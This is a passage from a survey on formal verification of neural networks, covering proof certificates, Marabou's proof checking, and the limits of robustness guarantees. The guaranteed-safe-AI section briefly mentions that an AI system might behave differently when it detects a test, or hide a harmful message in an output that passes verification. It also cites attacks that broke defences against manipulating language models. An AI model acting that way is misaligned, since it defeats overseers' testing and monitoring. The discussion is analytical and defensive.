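In the example, the inequalities are −2x1 ≤ −2.5 and x1 ≤ 1, and y = (1, 2). When the inequalities are multiplied by these weights and added, the x1 terms cancel and the right-hand side is −0.5. Such a y rules out a solution because any solution v would give the contradiction 0 = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb < 0. The harder half of the lemma guarantees that a suitable y exists whenever there is no solution, and the simplex method can find it without extra searching.

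A ReLU network isn't linear, so one list of multipliers isn't enough. The full proof object is the tree of splits, with a contradiction at every leaf:

| Leaf | A violation needs | Bounds that rule it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | h2 ≥ 2.5 | h2 ≤ 2 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1, taken twice | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

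The bound h2 ≤ 2 in the first row needs its own proof. It holds because x1 − x2 is at most 2 and the ReLU can't raise a positive number. A verifier derives many such bounds, and the proof object has to include each one it uses as a lemma, with a short proof.

The checker reads the network and the specification and writes down the inequalities itself. It then confirms that each split covers both signs of the same pre-activation, and that the multipliers for every lemma and leaf give the required result. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers.

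### Marabou's proofs

Marabou was the first verifier of the Reluplex type to produce proof objects. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports that Marabou proved 113 properties in the original experiments, and that checking failed at a total of only 77 leaves across their proof trees. The proof objects didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before Marabou starts recording the proof, so users still had to trust that part.

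Marabou uses a version of Farkas' lemma that is robust to rounding errors. It writes the linear parts of the network as equations, AV = 0, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable in V. For any list of multipliers w, the sum wᵀAV must be 0. The checker calculates the largest value this sum could take within the bounds, and if that value is negative, there is a contradiction. Since any w gives a true equation, a rounding error in w can stop it from proving a contradiction but can't create a false one, provided the checker calculates exactly.

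The proofs are often too large for the available memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that shortens them. The program starts from the contradiction at a leaf, works backwards through the lemmas the contradiction depends on, and deletes every lemma that no part of the proof needs.

It can also leave out a lemma that tightens a bound when the looser bound already gives a contradiction. In the first row of the table above, any upper bound on h2 below 2.5 is enough. If the verifier has already established that h2 ≤ 2.4, the proof doesn't need the lemma that lowers this bound to 2.

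The table gives averages for five of the six sets of problems that Isac and colleagues tried. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists, one per lemma or leaf. The first figure in each cell is for Marabou's ordinary proof objects and the second is for the shortened ones.

| Networks | Multiplier lists | Verification time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
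| Safe sets for controllers | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 3 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |

The shortening therefore increased verification time by up to 24%. This is in addition to the time taken to record a proof, which both figures include.

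For the collision-avoidance networks, Isac and colleagues allowed 16 GB of memory and five hours for each of 180 questions. Ordinary proof production ran out of memory on 57. When the program only deleted unused lemmas, without also exploiting slack, it never ran out of memory. It answered 151 questions and ran out of time on the other 29. The best verifiers that don't produce proofs take less than two minutes per question, although on faster hardware.

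The largest network in these experiments has 1,750 ReLUs and classifies handwritten digits. Isac and colleagues included every set of competition problems that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so the residual image classifiers that α,β-CROWN verifies are still far beyond what it can handle. The main obstacle is the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies as the main influence on proof size. Proof production also works with only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

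### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains. It is simpler than the verifier, but it could still have bugs, and rounding could make it accept a false contradiction.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a new checker, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker computes with exact numbers, and they proved that whenever it accepts a proof object, the property holds. Tobler and colleagues did similar work for Lipschitz certificates, but they verified the certifier itself, which is practical only because the certifier is so short.

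Exactness makes checking slower. An early report on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes several checking modes that trade reliability against speed.

### Proof formats for other verifiers

Marabou's proofs are specific to how Marabou works. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, two of whom also develop NeuralSAT, designed a format for many verifiers, called activation pattern tree proofs. The format uses the fact that these verifiers all split on whether ReLUs are on or off. Existing verifiers can produce such proofs efficiently, and Duong and colleagues proved their checking algorithm correct. On a benchmark of 16 networks, their checker performed much better than earlier work.

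*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions. The checker accepts a list of multipliers y if and only if every multiplier is nonnegative, yᵀA is exactly 0, and yᵀb is negative. It uses a similar test for lemmas, which state that a new inequality follows from the old ones. The old inequalities, weighted by the multipliers, must add up to the new one or to a stronger one.

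Because yᵀA must be exactly 0, the test fails if the right multiplier is 1/3 and a verifier stores 0.3333333. Someone therefore has to convert the verifier's rounded output into suitable fractions first. The certificates can be short. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, even if there are millions of inequalities. So far this work consists of theorems and small worked examples, and it is not known how well it would scale to large networks.

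### Proof assistants and what remains to be trusted

The theorems behind all these methods can contain mistakes too, and some published proofs about randomised smoothing were invalid. Researchers can guard against this with a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle. They write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step. The rest of the program may help to find the proof, but a bug there can't make a false theorem pass if the kernel is correct.

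Even after such a check, one still has to trust several things:

- **The kernel, and the machine that runs it.** If people turn a verified program into running code, they also have to trust the tool that does this. Slides from Lean (2026) give the example of a verified library for generating random noise, which Amazon uses in a data-privacy service. Its users have to trust a custom code extractor, though not Lean's compiler.
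- **The definitions and axioms.** The kernel confirms that the conclusion follows, but only a reader can judge whether "robust" in the formal text means what it should.
- **The translation of the network file.** If the checker takes its inequalities from a library that misreads average pooling, as auto_LiRPA did, it can accept a flawless proof about a different network.

Exact checking also doesn't remove the rounding in the network itself, which needs a separate allowance.

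### What AI changed in 2026

Formal proofs used to be very laborious. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Nobody has to read the whole proof to trust the result, because the kernel checks it.

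The same is happening with ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Tolmach and Klaus, who both work for a company that sells verification services, welcome such results but argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model of the program. Their argument applies equally to neural networks.

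For neural networks, making formal proofs easier to write should help most with work that people do only once, such as proving a theorem about a method or verifying a checker. The checker for Marabou was still unfinished in 2023, and the full correctness proof appeared in 2025. An AI system might now do this kind of work in days. But every new network or property needs its own tree of splits, and writing Lean proofs faster doesn't make that tree smaller.

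Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both state a long-term goal of requiring competitors to supply a proof object with every "proved" result. The 2026 rules didn't yet require one.

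## What a proved perturbation ball leaves out

A network can give wrong answers inside a certified ball if the ball contains images that should get different answers. This can happen even when the verifier has no bugs, allows for rounding and supplies a proof object that a second program has checked. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such errors in a network that was among the best certified of its time.

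### A correct proof and wrong answers

The network classifies MNIST digits. Its developers had trained it with CROWN-IBP and proved that it gives the right label on 87% of the test images even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that make people see a different digit. They produced the altered images in two ways:

- A program took 100 random test images. For each, it found a training image of a different digit, rotated and shifted that image slightly for a better match, and changed the test image towards it as far as the limit allowed.
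- One of the researchers altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels for an image were the same new digit.

| Largest change per pixel | Altered by | Images that people saw as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
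| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the people on only 63 images. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them only 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, but it counts an answer as right if it matches the original image's label, and for many of the altered images that label was no longer correct.

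The 12% doesn't measure how often the network would be wrong in ordinary use, because somebody designed those images to change the digit. But a robustness guarantee is supposed to cover worst cases like these.

### How a large ball forces mistakes

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). If each can change by 0.4, the background can rise to 0.4 and a stroke can fall to 0.6. That is enough to draw a new grey stroke and make an old one hard to see. At ε = 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so a network robust around every image would have to put all of them in one class.

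Let x₂ be the closest image to x that people would put in a different class. If ε is larger than the distance between them, x₂ lies in the ball around x. A proof that the network is robust at x then shows that it gives both images the same class, so if it is right about x, the proof also shows that it is wrong about x₂.

Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered images. Among the images that people saw as a different digit after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% and an adversarially trained network on none.

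The problem doesn't show up on the usual test images. Two clean digits nearly always differ by almost 1 in some pixel, so balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap, and one network can be robust on both. The network can also rely on features that are useful only on MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, but it helps to recognise one in MNIST and withstands changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel.

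A smaller ε avoids these forced errors but excludes many harmless changes. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of 19 is enough to replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. Any ball around the photograph that includes the noise therefore also includes the pineapple image. They proved that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a distance and one example of each class, we could label any image correctly by giving it the class of the nearest example.

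The certified radii for photographs are much smaller than this. The largest ImageNet radius in the smoothing results was 3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can fool people, which is about three times 8/255, the larger of the usual radii. Current certificates for clear photographs are therefore unlikely to force many errors of this kind.

Even in a small ball, a verifier can find a counterexample whose new label is acceptable because the original image is ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found within ε = 0.03. In one, the original was a 0 that also looked like a 6, and the network classified the perturbed image as a 6. When they checked the results for one network by hand, they judged the new label acceptable in 79 of 695 cases for MNIST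 and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10. They suggest accepting any label from a set of plausible ones for each image. A verifier can check this just as well, but somebody has to supply the sets. Afzal and colleagues used a vote among other classifiers, which can also be wrong.

### Rotations, lighting and camera motion

Many changes that matter in practice don't fit in a useful ball. If we shift a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edges of strokes change from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between the original and shifted images is then 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

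We can instead make the size of the shift the input. For a shift by a fraction t of a pixel, linear interpolation gives each pixel the value

(1 − t)p + tq,

where p is its old value and q is its neighbour's. A linear layer can compute this from t. If we put that layer in front of the classifier, the verifier has to consider only one input, between 0 and 1, instead of 784.

A change in brightness and contrast replaces each pixel value x with ax + b, which is also linear in a and b. Values outside the range 0 to 1 must be clipped, which two ReLUs can do, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals 0 when z < 0, z when 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and 1 when z > 1.

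Rotations are harder because the new pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. A verifier has to bound these curves with simpler functions. If it bounds every pixel separately, it also allows images in which each pixel is rotated by a different angle. Bounding each pixel with linear functions of the angle avoids much of this. Because the angle is a single parameter, the verifier can also split its range into thousands of small intervals.

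These proofs cover only the changes that their formula can describe. The formula ax + b describes a change in a camera's exposure, but not a shadow that falls across half of a road sign. Separate proofs for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and darker, which needs a proof whose specification includes both changes at once.

Proofs about camera motion also need a model of the scene, because when a camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. The verification competition's metaroom benchmark covers camera motion in an indoor scene. A proof about camera motion applies only to the modelled scene and the chosen range of movement, so it does not cover objects left out of the model.

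### Proofs relative to a generative model

Nobody has a simple formula for rain on a windscreen or for the variety of human handwriting. One can train a generative model G to produce such images from a short list of numbers z. For a classifier f, the specification becomes

f(G(z)) = the intended class, for every z in a set Z.

G is a network too, so a verifier can treat G and f as one larger network. Two benchmarks in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, dist-shift and cGAN, combine networks in this way. In cGAN, a generator draws a road with a car at a requested distance, and a second network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The estimate has to be close to the requested distance.

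Such a proof guarantees the right output for every image that G produces from Z, but not for real photographs that G can't produce. We could try to close this gap by also proving robustness in a ball of radius δ around every generated image, which would cover every real photograph within δ of a generated image. But we can measure that distance only for photographs we have collected, so the claim about future photographs again depends on sampling and on the same-distribution assumption.

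The intended class can also be wrong for the image generated. If someone asks G for a 9 and it draws a 4, the specification still requires the classifier to answer "9". Suppose the generator in cGAN draws every car two metres too far away and the second network underestimates every distance by two metres. The errors cancel and the property holds, although the distance estimates are wrong for the images.

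### Regions of embeddings and sets of sentences

With text, it is unclear what counts as a small change, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark therefore works with sentence embeddings. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. A small network then classifies the embedding. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

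The verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for every point in a box of embeddings. To see how this differs from a proof about sentences, imagine embeddings with only two numbers:

| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Do you like robots? | (0.4, 0.3) |
| r u a bot | (0.7, 0.3) |

The smallest box around the first two sentences runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in one direction and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the other. It also contains the third sentence, which asks something else, so a network proved to give the same answer throughout the box must get that sentence wrong, as happened with the large balls for MNIST. The fourth sentence means the same as the first but lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. Nearly all other points in the box are not the embedding of any sentence, and a counterexample at one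 of them may never occur in use.

A smaller box contains fewer unrelated sentences but also fewer paraphrases. Testing can show whether a particular box contains the paraphrases someone has collected, but nobody can list every way to ask a question. The proof also starts from the embedding, so if the language model embeds a sentence poorly, the classifier can be wrong even though its certificate is correct.

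### Why there is no proof that a chatbot is harmless

Size is one obstacle to verifying language models. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. A model with seven billion parameters has about 50 times as many as VGG-16, the large image classifier from the verification competition.

A language model also produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a whole answer therefore has to account for this feedback loop, as a proof about a collision-avoidance system has to account for its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts.

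So far researchers have obtained useful bounds only for small models or small parts of models, such as classifiers on top of embeddings, transformers trained on toy tasks, and single feedforward layers of a small language model. The theorems about models with billions of parameters bound only average errors.

A much faster verifier would still need a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after someone follows it, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the system's weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

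A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, avoids these difficulties but measures something different. A system can use none of the phrases and still explain how to make a poison. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works well in normal situations can fail once a capable system optimises for it.

Fact-checking is a narrower task, and it has no formal specification either. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) compared 121 works with the nine stages that professional fact-checkers follow. None of the works formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict. Programs can match new claims with old ones and write justifications, but nobody has defined when their output is correct. Verdicts are also hard to compare because fact-checking organisations use different scales, with no agreed conversion between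 them.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees to much more capable systems. Their 17 authors include Christian Szegedy, who led the 2013 work on adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
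- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They mainly argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss a serious failure, an attacker may search better than they did, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They draw a comparison with bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s, before better theory reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports using mathematical models more strongly than it supports using formal proofs.

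They also point out that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" can be defined in a model that contains positions and speeds. The verifier also doesn't have to analyze the neural network. It can check each proposed action or piece of code before anyone uses it, so the proof only has to cover that output rather than a network with billions of weights.

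The guarantee then depends much more on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most p in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For an hour of one-second steps (n = 3,600) with p = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is below 3%. Guaranteeing 99% would require good evidence that p is below about one in 360,000.

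### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three components only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Another critic gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Formal methods helped show that the design of its landing computer was free of certain errors, but no one proved that the rover would land safely on Mars.

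*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when they disagree. The proof then only has to show that the backup can still recover within the next step or two. This is a good answer for a machine with a safe fallback, such as a vehicle that can stop. It helps less when a single output, such as a published piece of dangerous information, can't be taken back.

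The two sides also disagree about how hard it would be to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds says it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The other side replies that the proof needn't simulate a human body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus into a cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable if the aim is caution. But the proof would cover only infection, so DNA that codes for a toxin could pass, because a toxin can harm people without infecting them.

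Critics also suggest that a very capable system could hide a harmful message in an answer that passes verification. One proposed defence is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a unique solution, though, so a weaker version limits the system's freedom to choose among solutions.

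The defence agrees with the critics about chatbots. It describes natural language as too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, and recommends the approach for areas that are scientifically well understood, such as power grids and supply chains.

The 2026 results have largely shown that AI can greatly reduce the work of writing proofs soon enough, which some critics had doubted. It is less clear how much AI will help with world models and specifications.

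### From world models to firewalls

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains the change in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General models were improving so fast that paying a team to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile, so ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely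 international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. A firewall is much easier to specify than harmless advice, because engineers can define exactly which network traffic it should let through. An AI system may write both the code and the proof. The guarantee then applies to the firewall and doesn't depend on the properties of the neural network that wrote it.

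## Which results have lasted: defences judged by attack and guarantees judged by proof

Proofs in this field should be more stable than experimental results, because a better attack can overturn a claim that rests on failed attacks but not a correct proof. Published proofs are sometimes wrong, though, and some experimental results have held up well. Both kinds of result now go back almost ten years, so we can compare how well they have lasted.

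### Seven of nine defences

The machine learning conference ICLR accepted a dozen papers on defences against adversarial examples for its 2018 meeting. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Six failed completely and a seventh partly. The researchers published these results in February, before the conference took place.

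The seven defences stopped attacks such as PGD by making the gradient useless, but the adversarial examples were still there. These attacks follow the gradient, which is the direction that worsens the answer fastest. One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to 0.66 doesn't change this row, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

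The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the defences. The perturbation size was 0.031 in ℓ∞ (about 8/255), except in the second row, which uses an ℓ2 distance.

| Defence | Images | Originally reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
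| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards a more probable one with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The researchers behind the random resizing had considered an attack that covers many more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues left out two accepted papers with provable claims. They don't explain why, but an attack is the wrong test for such a claim. If the proof is correct, no attack inside the certified set can succeed, and readers can find any errors by checking the proof. The other defences have no proof to check. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works.

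### Better testing, same outcome

Testing improved as more researchers used adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no papers used them in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

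The successful attacks didn't require new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Common sense was enough to cast doubt on one defence, which reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞. Changes that large can turn every image into the same grey, as with the MNIST digits. A classifier then can't exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, so the attack used to test the defence must have failed for some reason other than robustness.

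Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences because each illustrated a different idea, so we can't treat the result as a failure rate for all defences. But they chose them before knowing the results, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked. More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

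### The empirical method that lasted

The two ICLR defences whose claims held were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims of the better known one, by Madry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. It has an advantage over the others because it doesn't try to make attacks fail. The network learns from the examples PGD finds during training, so the defence needs PGD to work well.

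Adversarial training often worked less well when combined with another defence. With thermometer encoding added, accuracy under attack was 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with many of the combined defences they tested. If the added defence stops the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

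By 2024, larger networks and more training data had raised the figure from 47% to about 74%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counts adversarial training as empirically robust in 2026, but says that it scales poorly with model size, doesn't carry over to other kinds of changes, and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Eight years of attacks are good evidence that most of this robustness is real, although verifiers can prove very little of it.

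### An estimate that looked like a guarantee

The robustness score CLEVER, from 2018, was meant to avoid the weaknesses of testing by attack. It is based on a local form of the Lipschitz certificate. If L is the steepest slope of the margin within distance R of an image, then the margin at the image divided by L is a proved radius, as long as it is at most R. Nobody could calculate L for a large ImageNet network, so CLEVER measures the slope at many random points and estimates L using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

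Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high, and the user gets no warning. Goodfellow's example is a network that first rounds every brightness value to one of 255 levels. Its output changes in steps and is flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER measures only slopes of zero and rates the network as highly robust. The theorem doesn't apply to functions that jump, but it does apply if each jump is replaced by a very steep ramp. Suppose a network has a single input and the ramps cover a ten-millionth of its range. Then 204,800 random samples, the number CLEVER's developers used per image and target class in one ImageNet experiment, would have a 98% chance of missing every ramp.

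The developers replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how the network works. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), they calculated slopes as if the rounding step weren't there, using the technique Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. With this change, coarser rounding no longer raised the score of an ImageNet network. For the class most easily confused with the right one, the score fell from 0.14 to 0.10.

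Weng and colleagues conclude that this remedies the concerns, but it does so only for a staircase that the user knows about. The score is still an estimate from samples, and a network can have unintended steep places that random sampling misses. The theorem behind CLEVER is still true, but it doesn't guarantee the estimated score.

### A true theorem with a faulty proof

Proofs deserve the same scrutiny. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found a gap in each half of Katz and colleagues' proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

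The easier half is showing that the problem belongs to NP, which requires short evidence for every "yes". The usual evidence is a counterexample, which we can check by running the network on it once. But inputs are real numbers, and the original proof didn't show that some counterexample can be written down with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once we know the pattern, only a linear problem is left, which we can solve in polynomial time.

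The other half translates 3-SAT formulas into networks and has to exclude inputs such as 0.5. The part of the network meant to do this accepted every number between 0 and 1. If all inputs are 0.5, every term is 0.5, negated or not. The three terms of each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula seems to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced this part with one that works. Katz and colleagues also repaired it in an extended version of their paper, but left the first gap open.

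The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) strengthens it by showing that the reachability problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### A false lemma about pairs of neurons

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) presented LipSDP, a semidefinite program for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. The most accurate of its three variants relies on a lemma about pairs of neurons. According to the lemma, when a change in the input changes the gap between two neurons' pre-activations, the gap between their outputs changes in the same direction and by no more than that.

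This is false, as a small example shows:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The two pre-activations always differ by 1, so by the lemma the difference between the outputs, which is f, would also be constant. But f is 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, published a similar counterexample. Their network resembles a cosine curve and has a true Lipschitz constant of about 1, but the faulty variant accepts any positive constant, however small. With a constant of 0.001, the proved radii would be about a thousand times too large. They also refute the lemma directly, with two ReLUs for which a quantity that should never be negative comes to −3. (They print −2, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

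So this theorem is not valid in its full form, but its two other variants, which don't use pairs of neurons, still are. Little else depended on the faulty variant, because Fazlyab and colleagues had found it too slow for even modestly large networks. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) builds on a valid variant, as does *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), which mentions the counterexamples. But a January 2023 copy of the original paper still contains the faulty lemma, so a reader who hasn't heard of the correction could easily use it.

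### Certificates for the wrong classifier

Cohen and colleagues' theorem on randomised smoothing compares the vote at an image x with the vote at a nearby image, using the same noise level σ for both. Three later works chose the best σ for each test image and used the same formula to compute its certificate. But a program that chooses σ for each input may choose a different one for the nearby image, and the theorem doesn't cover that vote. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, concluded that these certificates were not justified.

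The error can be serious. Noise nearly always moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 27.7 when σ = 0.5, and about 24.9 when σ = 0.45. A base classifier could answer A for everything more than 26.3 away from x, and B for everything closer. At x with σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy gets A, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.8. If the program uses σ = 0.45 for an image right next to x, almost every noisy copy of that image gets B, even though the image is well within that radius.

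Súkeník and colleagues proved a corrected theorem that lets σ vary, but only very slowly. If A gets 99.9% of the votes for a CIFAR-10 image, their method can't certify any other image whose σ is more than 4.7% lower, however close the two images are. For ImageNet the limit is 0.6%. As in the example, an image has so many colour values that the size of the noise reveals σ.

Cohen and colleagues' own theorem, which holds σ constant, was never in doubt. The developers of one of the three methods acknowledged the error and changed their approach. Four years later, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still warned of the same error.

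A correct theorem can also fail to apply because a program breaks an unstated assumption. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) describes false certificates caused by rounding, and also a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. We can't infer this classifier's later answers from the votes counted during certification.

### How the two records compare

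No one has audited a set of proofs in this field the way Athalye and colleagues audited defences, so we don't know what share of published proofs is wrong. In all three cases above, people trying to extend the work found the error. A faulty proof that nobody builds on could go unnoticed for much longer. Faults in verification programs are a separate problem.

The errors did differ in how much they invalidated. When an attack broke one of the ICLR defences, usually little or none of its robustness remained. An error in a proof affects only the results that depend on the faulty step. The whole NP-completeness theorem still held, as did two of the three LipSDP variants and the constant-noise theorem for smoothing.

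Results can also age without being wrong:

| What happens | Results judged by attack | Results judged by proof |
|---|---|---|
| The claim proves false | 80% accuracy under attack for thermometer encoding | The bounds of LipSDP's most accurate variant |
| The claim is true but matters less | Accuracy under attacks that take only one step | Properties of an early collision-avoidance prototype |
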